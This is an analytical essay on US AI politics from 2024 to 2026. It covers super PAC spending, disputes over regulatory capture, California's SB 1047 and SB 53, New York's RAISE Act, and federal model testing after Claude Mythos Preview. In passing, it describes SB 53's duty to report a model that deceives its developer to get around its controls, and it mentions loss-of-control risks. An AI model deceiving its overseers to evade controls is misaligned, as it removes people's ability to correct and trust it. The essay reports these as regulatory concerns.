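Neither network is open about all its money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives a total for Leading the Future that is about $60 million more than its super PACs have disclosed. Some of the difference may be money promised but not yet given, and some may have gone to the network's own 501(c)(4), Build American AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

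The safety side is at least as secretive about its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given only $20 million when Public First Action announced its $80 million. About three-quarters of the money therefore came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify.

The filings don't support a picture of two companies fighting through their political committees. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted personally, and that it had no "visibility" into Leading the Future's operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes that the company was so removed from the network. But many OpenAI employees objected to Leading the Future. *OpenAI Employees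 Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven of them gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supporters of tighter rules set up partly to oppose it. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that by October Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and had called the affair "so much of a distraction".

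Meta has its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists $1.9 million in spending, some of it on state races in Texas, and another $65 million in two committees that were dormant. These sums suggest that companies care as much about state legislatures as about Congress.

### The 2026 midterm elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of it went to primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates. Based on federal records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on one man.

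Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, nearly all its spending against candidates. His supporters, including smaller pro-safety groups, spent $19 million, Fortune (2026) reported. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and said on election night that he wouldn't be "taking my cues" from either AI company. Leading the Future therefore defeated Bores without getting a friendlier congressman, and Public First lost even though its candidate had much more money behind him.

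Both networks supported candidates from both parties. Spending on Bores made Public First's total look more Democratic. Excluding that spending, the group had spent about $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans, according to records compiled before the election.

After New York, the networks mostly avoided close contests. By late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

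In the closest races, most Republicans who received money from either network lost. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. But people may have voted against data centres because they worried about electricity bills or water, so these results are better evidence that the industry is unpopular than that voters fear losing control of AI.

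The results are also weak evidence of whether the spending worked, because a national swing against Republicans would have defeated many of these candidates whoever paid for their advertisements. A high win rate wouldn't have proved much either, since it can come from backing favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Giving money to a certain winner doesn't change who sits in Congress, though it may make the winner more willing to listen to the donor. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

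### Who pays for the safety community

Sacks is right that a few donors pay for much of the work on AI safety. *Longtermist Funders*, a wiki page useful only as a rough guide, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, supplies about $65 million a year, or 55 per cent of the funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supplies another 25 per cent. Those figures imply a total of about $118 million a year, compared with the roughly $9 million that *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites for 2017. Leading the Future's disclosed income is smaller but comes from even fewer people.

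Such concentration can distort research, because researchers who hope for another grant have a reason not to contradict the funder. The donors also have a financial interest in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, took part in it. Rules that suited Anthropic would make those investments more valuable. But Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would probably cost Anthropic's investors a great deal of money.

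The accusation may become stronger as AI companies make their employees rich. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly wealthy staff to look for ways to influence policy within a year and to find only a handful of advocacy organisations able to use their money. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) quotes an estimate that new philanthropic spending on all causes could reach $37 billion to $100 billion a year. One per cent of the lower figure would be three times the present total for AI safety. The field would then depend much more on people who made their fortunes by building frontier models.

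Accelerationists also accuse the safety community of "astroturfing", which means passing off a professional campaign as a popular movement. Their main example is Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against AI. The partisan newsletter article *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published by The Dossier, calls it a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists disguised as something conservatives could support. The claim about its origins is largely correct. The group's co-founder Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme, confirmed in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* that he had been discussing its creation with leaders of the Center for AI Safety since the summer of 2025.

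The group's supporters had a right to know that. But Allen found the warnings compelling, if exaggerated, and most Republicans in the YouGov poll described earlier already wanted the government to play a role, so the organisers didn't have to invent the opinion. Leading the Future's non-profit also runs what it presents as grassroots campaigns, so both camps use the tactic.

### Alexander's defence of the safety community

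Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, replied to these accusations in October 2026. He argues first that experts with no stake in the large companies are as worried as those who have one. Most of the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey were academics. The survey found widespread worry about extinction, and 72 per cent of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority.

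Some people have also risked or given up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, though refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. LeCun, who doesn't share their concerns, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Alexander's second argument is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. His 2026 proposal to slow down has much the same aim. Alexander adds that a corporate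 plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". It would certainly be risky, because a company that tells the public its product might kill everyone invites much harsher rules than it would choose for itself.

This evidence counts strongly against the claim that companies invented the danger to sell products. It counts less strongly against the charge of regulatory capture, which doesn't require anyone to be lying. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors. An AI company can sincerely believe in the danger and still profit from rules that restrict its competitors. Amodei's 2013 views predate his stake in an AI company, so they don't show how that stake has affected his judgement since.

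The charge of regulatory capture therefore has to be judged one rule at a time. When Anthropic (2026) announced its second gift, it asked for independent evaluation of models that pose catastrophic risks, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous releases. Those rules would apply to Anthropic before almost anyone else, but they would still favour the company if small rivals also had to comply. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. A rule that covered only the most capable models would avoid most of this problem.

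Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. It justifies both on national security grounds, but critics have their best case on these proposals because both would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

A different reply comes from inside the safety community. *What just happened?*, an essay on a LessWrong mirror site, complains that the community hardly criticised AI companies until recently, and names Alexander's early objection to OpenAI as one of the few exceptions. If that is right, ties to the companies did more to keep safety advocates quiet than to make them raise false alarms. Alexander's list of people who quit and spoke out can't show how many others stayed and said nothing. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that much of the research people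 call alignment makes a chatbot easier to sell. Safety and sales overlap there because customers also want models that follow instructions, so a company's spending on such work is poor evidence of either motive.

### Johnston's account of the backlash

Coxon's resignation thread drew 173 million views, and a wave of attacks on AI safety advocates followed. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to trace their source. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted those from several dozen accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common just after the resignation.

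Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, other groups that oppose regulation, or the White House. He concludes that the accusation of a bought campaign applies to the accusers as much as to their targets. He also concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny, and that some frequent posters had no known links to the industry, including a few on the left who consider the warnings hype.

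Johnston isn't a neutral observer, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns over AI companies' conduct and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. His method also makes the industry look more dominant than it may be. He searched for attacks on the safety community and mapped the people who made them, but did not do the same for posts supporting it, many of which would presumably lead back to the groups that Coefficient Giving and Tallinn fund. The timing is weak evidence of coordination, because a post that 173 million people see will provoke its opponents even if nobody organises them. His article establishes that people with a financial interest in light regulation helped spread the attacks, but not that anyone paid for them.

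### Why an interest doesn't refute a conclusion

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a proposed safety rule is necessary. An independent expert recommends it, and the legislator believes such an expert would do so 80 per cent of the time if the rule were necessary and 20 per cent if it weren't. The legislator should then raise the estimate to 31 per cent. If the recommendation comes instead from a lobbyist who would make it in either case, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. The lobbyist's fee is a good reason to ignore the recommendation, but not to think the rule less necessary than before.

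People who call their opponents paid shills usually treat a financial motive as proof that a claim is false. But Andreessen would profit from light regulation, and Anthropic might profit from some kinds of strict regulation, whether or not AI is dangerous. It makes more sense to give extra weight to people who have little to gain. Kokotajlo and Coxon are more credible about the danger than a chief executive, and academics such as Narayanan and Kapoor are more credible in arguing against restrictions than an investor. These people disagree with one another, so the dispute would continue even if no money were involved.

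Money can still make the dispute harder to settle. The super PAC model that Leading the Future copied depends on campaigning against a few opponents so that others keep quiet. The reporting rule in the earlier worked example could appeal to both sides, but a legislator thinking of sponsoring one now has to consider whether it will bring an $8 million campaign against them. A large donor who prefers no rule to a modest one can block an agreement that most voters would accept.

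Spending by one side also brings in money for the other. Axios reported in June that Public First Action's organisers attributed their rise in donations to a backlash against the pro-industry super PACs. This gives both networks an incentive to exaggerate the danger their opponents pose, and each new donation gives the other side more evidence that it faces a bought campaign. When Amodei set out a legislative plan in November 2026, Sacks called it "regulatory capture".

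This effect has limits, since Brockman withdrew under pressure from his staff and Lasher won without large sums from either network. Bores thought the money spent for and against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

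## The legislative record from 2023 to 2025

Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores after he co-wrote one of the first American laws on frontier models. That law and its counterpart in California grew out of bills that would have barred developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The signed versions mainly require developers to disclose how they manage the danger.

### What SB 1047 would have required

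The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, using computing power that cost over $100 million. The threshold for operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the bill covered only models that had not yet been built.

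The bill was aimed at "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer would have had duties at each stage:

1. Before training a model, it had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a written safety protocol.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
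3. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a licence or any other permission. They would have had to produce evidence about their models, but not to prove that the models were safe. If the Attorney General sued, the state would have had to persuade a court that the developer had been careless. The state could have collected the largest fines only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though it could have asked a court for an order sooner.

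Earlier drafts came closer to requiring proof. One required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final bill instead required "reasonable care", a standard for the developer's conduct that a careful developer can show it has met even when nobody can guarantee how the model will turn out.

Another draft exempted developers who could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer has to train a model before it can test it. The Assembly committee agreed that the provision was confusing and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have had to assess its risks.

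### The argument over evidence

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that governments had a history of waiting for technology to do harm and then lamenting it. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen", he said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and the sponsors listed Elon Musk among its backers in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Employees of leading AI companies also supported the bill in a signed statement, warning that the most powerful models might "soon pose severe risks", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

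Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but judged them probable and serious enough to justify testing and precautions. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That argument is weak, because a company has to pay for audits and lawyers even if the danger is imaginary. Their stronger point was that the largest developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required.

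Anthropic (2024) gave the bill qualified support. It had objected to an earlier version that would have had a new state agency issue detailed guidance and enforce it before any harm occurred. After amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It expected AI to make serious misuse possible in perhaps one to three years, while methods of preventing misuse were still closer to research problems than to established practice. It therefore wanted rules that made companies responsible for results and let them choose the methods. Its forecast held up fairly well, since several developers were adding precautionary safeguards by 2025.

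Some of the bill's opponents thought there was too little evidence to justify it. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, wrote that the standards and tests the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped, and that there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They wanted legislators to deal with demonstrable misuse, such as scams and non-consensual pornography, and to prevent biological weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. They were right about the tests, but poor tests also make it harder for a developer to know that a model is safe, which is a reason to doubt the companies' reassurances as well as the bill's requirements.

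Business groups mostly objected to regulating the technology rather than its uses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047's requirements premature (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024), and a coalition letter published by the technology trade group NetChoice (2024) complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Punishing misuse works well when there is a culprit to punish and the victims can recover, but it does much less about a model that escapes its developer's control or an attack that kills thousands of people.

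OpenAI (2024) hardly discussed the evidence. It supported the bill's aims but argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter for the federal government, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that America had to stay ahead of China. It cited President Biden's executive order on AI as proof that federal work was under way, but President Trump revoked the order five months later. Anthropic, by contrast, had told Newsom that it doubted Congress would act in time.

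### Newsom's veto and the expert report

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he would not accept a law that was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, by which he seems to have meant evidence of how their capabilities were likely to develop.

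More specifically, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. Meeting both objections would require a law that covered more models but fewer uses, and he didn't explain how to write one before anyone knew which small models were dangerous.

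Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a report on how California should govern AI. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Bengio (2024) had replied to her in *Fortune*. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025. Bengio and Narayanan were among the draft's reviewers.

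The report did not endorse any bill, but it rejected the idea that policymakers must see harm before they act. Bommasani and colleagues argued that good evidence includes predictions from modelling, simulations, historical cases and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They favoured relying on such evidence because the science of AI is too immature to offer the kind of trials used in medicine, and because early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse, as the history of the internet shows.

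The California Report on Frontier AI Policy acknowledged that the available evidence was poor, partly because companies disclosed so little. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, under which developers should publish information about their safety practices, outside evaluators and whistleblowers should have legal protection, and reports of harm should be collected after release. These measures would produce more evidence, but the report left open how much evidence would justify stopping a release. It also called size thresholds imperfect but often necessary, which weakened one of Newsom's grounds for vetoing SB 1047.

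### SB 53: disclosure and incident reports

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office presented the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

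SB 53 requires these large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any risk assessments for models they use internally. Unlike SB 1047, the law doesn't require an outside audit or forbid releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

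SB 53 makes developers' voluntary promises legally binding by requiring them to follow their own frameworks. But each company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. To win a case, the Attorney General must prove that a company broke its framework, misled the public or failed to make a required report. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, but it can't penalise a company just because its framework is weak. The burden of proof shifts to the developer only when an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their being punished. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the whistleblowing.

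SB 53's reporting rules provide timely warning of only some incidents. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is harmed, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. But the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control must be reported only if it results in death or injury. SB 1047 would have required developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The public will also learn about incidents slowly under SB 53, because individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first annual summary isn't due until 2027.

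### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. The RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have required developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models to write a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and add appropriate safeguards. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

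Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of it with language from SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the fines by 90 percent. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act with agreed amendments |
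|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release of an unreasonably risky model** | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| **What a developer must show** | Reasonable care | That it follows its published framework | Appropriate safeguards | That it follows its published framework |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
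| **Largest fine** | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047's largest fine for a first violation would have been $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent than the fine.

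### The federal government changes sides

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 had also relied on disclosure. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. Companies didn't have to prove that the model was safe or wait for approval. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

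Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He said safety concerns still had a place but warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suggested that when established companies ask for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the companies.

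The administration's plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), turned this view into instructions. Agencies were to find and remove rules that unnecessarily hindered AI, and to limit some funding for states whose AI laws might make the money less effective. The plan also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not specify which laws qualified.

The same plan acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The administration called for research on how models work, better testing methods and a programme to improve control of AI systems. It therefore accepted one of the safety community's main factual claims and sought more evidence, but did not require developers to prove anything before release.

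### The fight over preemption

Some accelerationists wanted to stop the states from acting at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specific to AI. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, noted that Congress was still debating the moratorium when California's expert report came out. The moratorium went further than permissionless innovation, because it would have kept states from enforcing new AI laws even if there was strong evidence of harm. General laws against fraud or negligence would still have applied.

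On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The opposition was less united than that margin suggests. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had been negotiating a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' rights. After Blackburn abandoned the deal, Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it too. Many Republicans objected mainly to Congress blocking state laws without replacing them with national protections. The vote showed little support for a blanket ban on state action, but it isn't evidence that 99 senators wanted tighter rules for frontier models.

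Supporters tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states that had them. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

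A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law is unlawful. The order told White House advisers to draft a national law for Congress to preempt state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Leading the Future was still campaigning for such a law in the 2026 elections, so preemption remains a goal of the accelerationists rather than settled law. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027.

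California legislators wrote SB 53 with preemption in mind. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the state accept incident reports made under a federal standard that is at least as strict. It also bars California cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Europe's duties before harm

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer who disputes the presumption must provide arguments against it, so the Act does reverse the burden of proof on this point.

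Systems for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, must also pass an assessment before anyone sells them. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and legislators later agreed to wait until December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Industry had lobbied for a delay, but the technical standards also weren't ready. Without standards that define compliance, a company can't easily show that it has met a requirement. Lofgren and Eshoo had raised much the same objection to SB 1047.

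### Why the states settled on disclosure

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act may have focused on disclosure because it was the most that both sides could accept. People who expect a catastrophe get earlier warnings, while people who doubt the danger avoid restrictions and may get evidence that they were right. The letters about SB 1047 support this explanation. Anthropic thought transparency had "very few downsides", and Lofgren and Eshoo praised the bill's public reporting and whistleblower protections while asking the legislature to reject the rest. Li and Bengio disagreed about SB 1047, but Li co-led a report that recommended more disclosure, and Bengio reviewed it.

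Disclosure was acceptable to most safety advocates, some developers and many moderate critics of SB 1047, but not to the accelerationists who wanted states to stay out altogether. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that TechNet and other trade groups opposed even SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. The state Senate passed the bill 29 to 8 in its final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Ten weeks after Newsom signed it, Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws.

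The explanation also leaves out the legislatures, which had been willing to go further. Majorities in both states passed bills that banned unreasonably risky releases, but the governors insisted on less. Lobbying may well account for that. A company that has lost in a legislature needs to persuade only the governor, and governors worry about employers leaving. Google and Meta had both raised concerns about SB 1047, and Meta warned that it would make California unfavourable to AI development, as ThePrint reported. Still, nobody can tell from the public letters whether Newsom and Hochul gave in to pressure or were persuaded, and lobbying did not prevent either law.

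Models improved quickly between the two California bills, and developers became less confident that they could rule out dangerous capabilities. If Newsom had been waiting only for better evidence of where AI was heading, he should have been more willing to accept a strict law in 2025 than in 2024. The evidence therefore doesn't explain why the rules became weaker, though doubts about it do help explain why the weaker laws required reporting instead of, say, subsidizing safety research.

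Federalism explains a different part of the record. OpenAI objected to SB 1047 mainly because it was a state law, and a state intrudes less on national security by requiring documents than by deciding which models a company may release. Federalism also helps explain the 99–1 vote, since senators who disagreed about AI could agree to protect their own states' laws. But it can't fully explain why California and New York chose disclosure, because they could have kept a duty of reasonable care, which state courts routinely apply to other products.

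Competition with China probably mattered more in Washington. OpenAI cited it in its letter, as did Lofgren and Eshoo in theirs, and the Action Plan's full title begins with "Winning the Race". It gives officials a reason to resist anything that might delay a release, but much less reason to resist requirements to publish documents. Still, fear of China does not seem to have been decisive, since it would have given Congress a strong motive to pass the moratorium, and Congress refused.

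Cost may be the simplest reason. By 2025 most of the largest developers already published safety frameworks, as noted in SB 53's findings, so the law required them to do reliably what they were mostly doing anyway. Senator Scott Wiener's office had similarly described SB 1047 as codifying existing promises. But SB 1047 would also have exposed developers to large fines if their precautions proved inadequate. SB 53 left out that liability, the compulsory audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which were the parts most likely to cost a company money or delay a model.

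## The 2026 record: from model testing to the call for a slowdown

In 2026 several AI companies began asking for rules that SB 53 had left out, including one that would let the government stop a model's release. Their leaders said new evidence of what AI could do had changed their minds. The Trump administration had much of the same evidence and began testing more models, but it refused to restrict them.

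### Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software before attackers had anything as good.

Calling an AI model too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so people had reason to doubt Anthropic's claim about Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, meaning to turn them into working attacks. It put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them, so the review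 gives more support to Anthropic's decision to hold the model back than to its hopes for Glasswing.

Anthropic held back models of this class only until 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This looks like an if-then commitment that worked, since the company found a dangerous capability, delayed the release and added protections. But Anthropic alone decided when the protections were good enough.

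In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos "proves beyond doubt" that AI models now matter to national strategy. He said that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had expected serious risks but couldn't tell what form they would take or how to test for them, so laws written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. The company had therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and, early in 2026, Illinois, hoping they would produce the evidence for better-aimed rules. Amodei now thought that evidence had arrived. He wanted frontier models to go through outside testing, as aircraft do, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed.

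Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. Developers whose models passed a threshold of computing power would have to submit them for testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only over those risks, and only after an outside assessment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and that in effect only the Commerce Department could stop a model.

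Mythos was direct evidence for only the first of the four areas, hacking. Amodei forecast that biological risks might soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. His forecast is reasonable because Mythos got its hacking ability from general improvements that could also produce other dangerous skills. A sceptic could still accept tests for hacking and wait for evidence on the other areas, which is roughly what the White House did.

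### Federal testing from May to August

In May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test the companies' models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed similar agreements in 2024, renegotiated theirs. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

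The administration's practice changed less than its tone. CAISI is the Biden-era AI safety institute under a new name, and it had kept testing models after Trump took office. Officials also seem to have stayed wary of people from the safety-minded companies. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out as CAISI's director after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before their release. The order gave the government 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump had planned to sign the 90-day version in late May but put it off after objections from industry and David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser. The order also required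 the National Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

PPC Land argues that Trump's order follows the same logic as the Biden order he had revoked seventeen months earlier, because both let the government see powerful models before the public does. But the orders differ in two major ways. Biden required companies to report their own test results, while Trump invited them to let the government test their models itself. Trump's order is also narrower, covering hacking and national security rather than AI safety in general. Even so, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* pointed out that it departed from the administration's earlier directives, which had avoided such measures. The order's focus on hacking and its timing, weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, suggest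 that Mythos influenced it.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that they went through it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that the threshold for submitting a model is classified. On the day of the briefing the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. Semafor noted that unless it was published, companies that weren't at the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to opt in.

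Thirty days is long enough for only some tests. Testers can find out fairly quickly whether a model can break into a practice network by letting it try. Laboratory trials of biological risk take much longer, as Anthropic had found. A short review is therefore much better suited to the danger Mythos had already demonstrated than to those Amodei was forecasting.

The framework put no burden of proof on anyone. A company could skip the review, or submit a model, get an alarming result and release it anyway. The framework resembles the process measures that Casper and colleagues recommended, except that the evidence goes mainly to the government and the public may never see it.

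### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

On 28 July, while officials were finishing the framework, more than 1,100 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter calling for further action. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The signatories wanted the means to slow down, such as ways to check that others were slowing down too, not an immediate pause. People could support developing these means without agreeing on when to use them. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the signatories wanted to make late action more effective. The letter also addressed a practical objection to the 2023 pause letter, which had called for an immediate and verifiable pause although nobody had a tested way to verify one.

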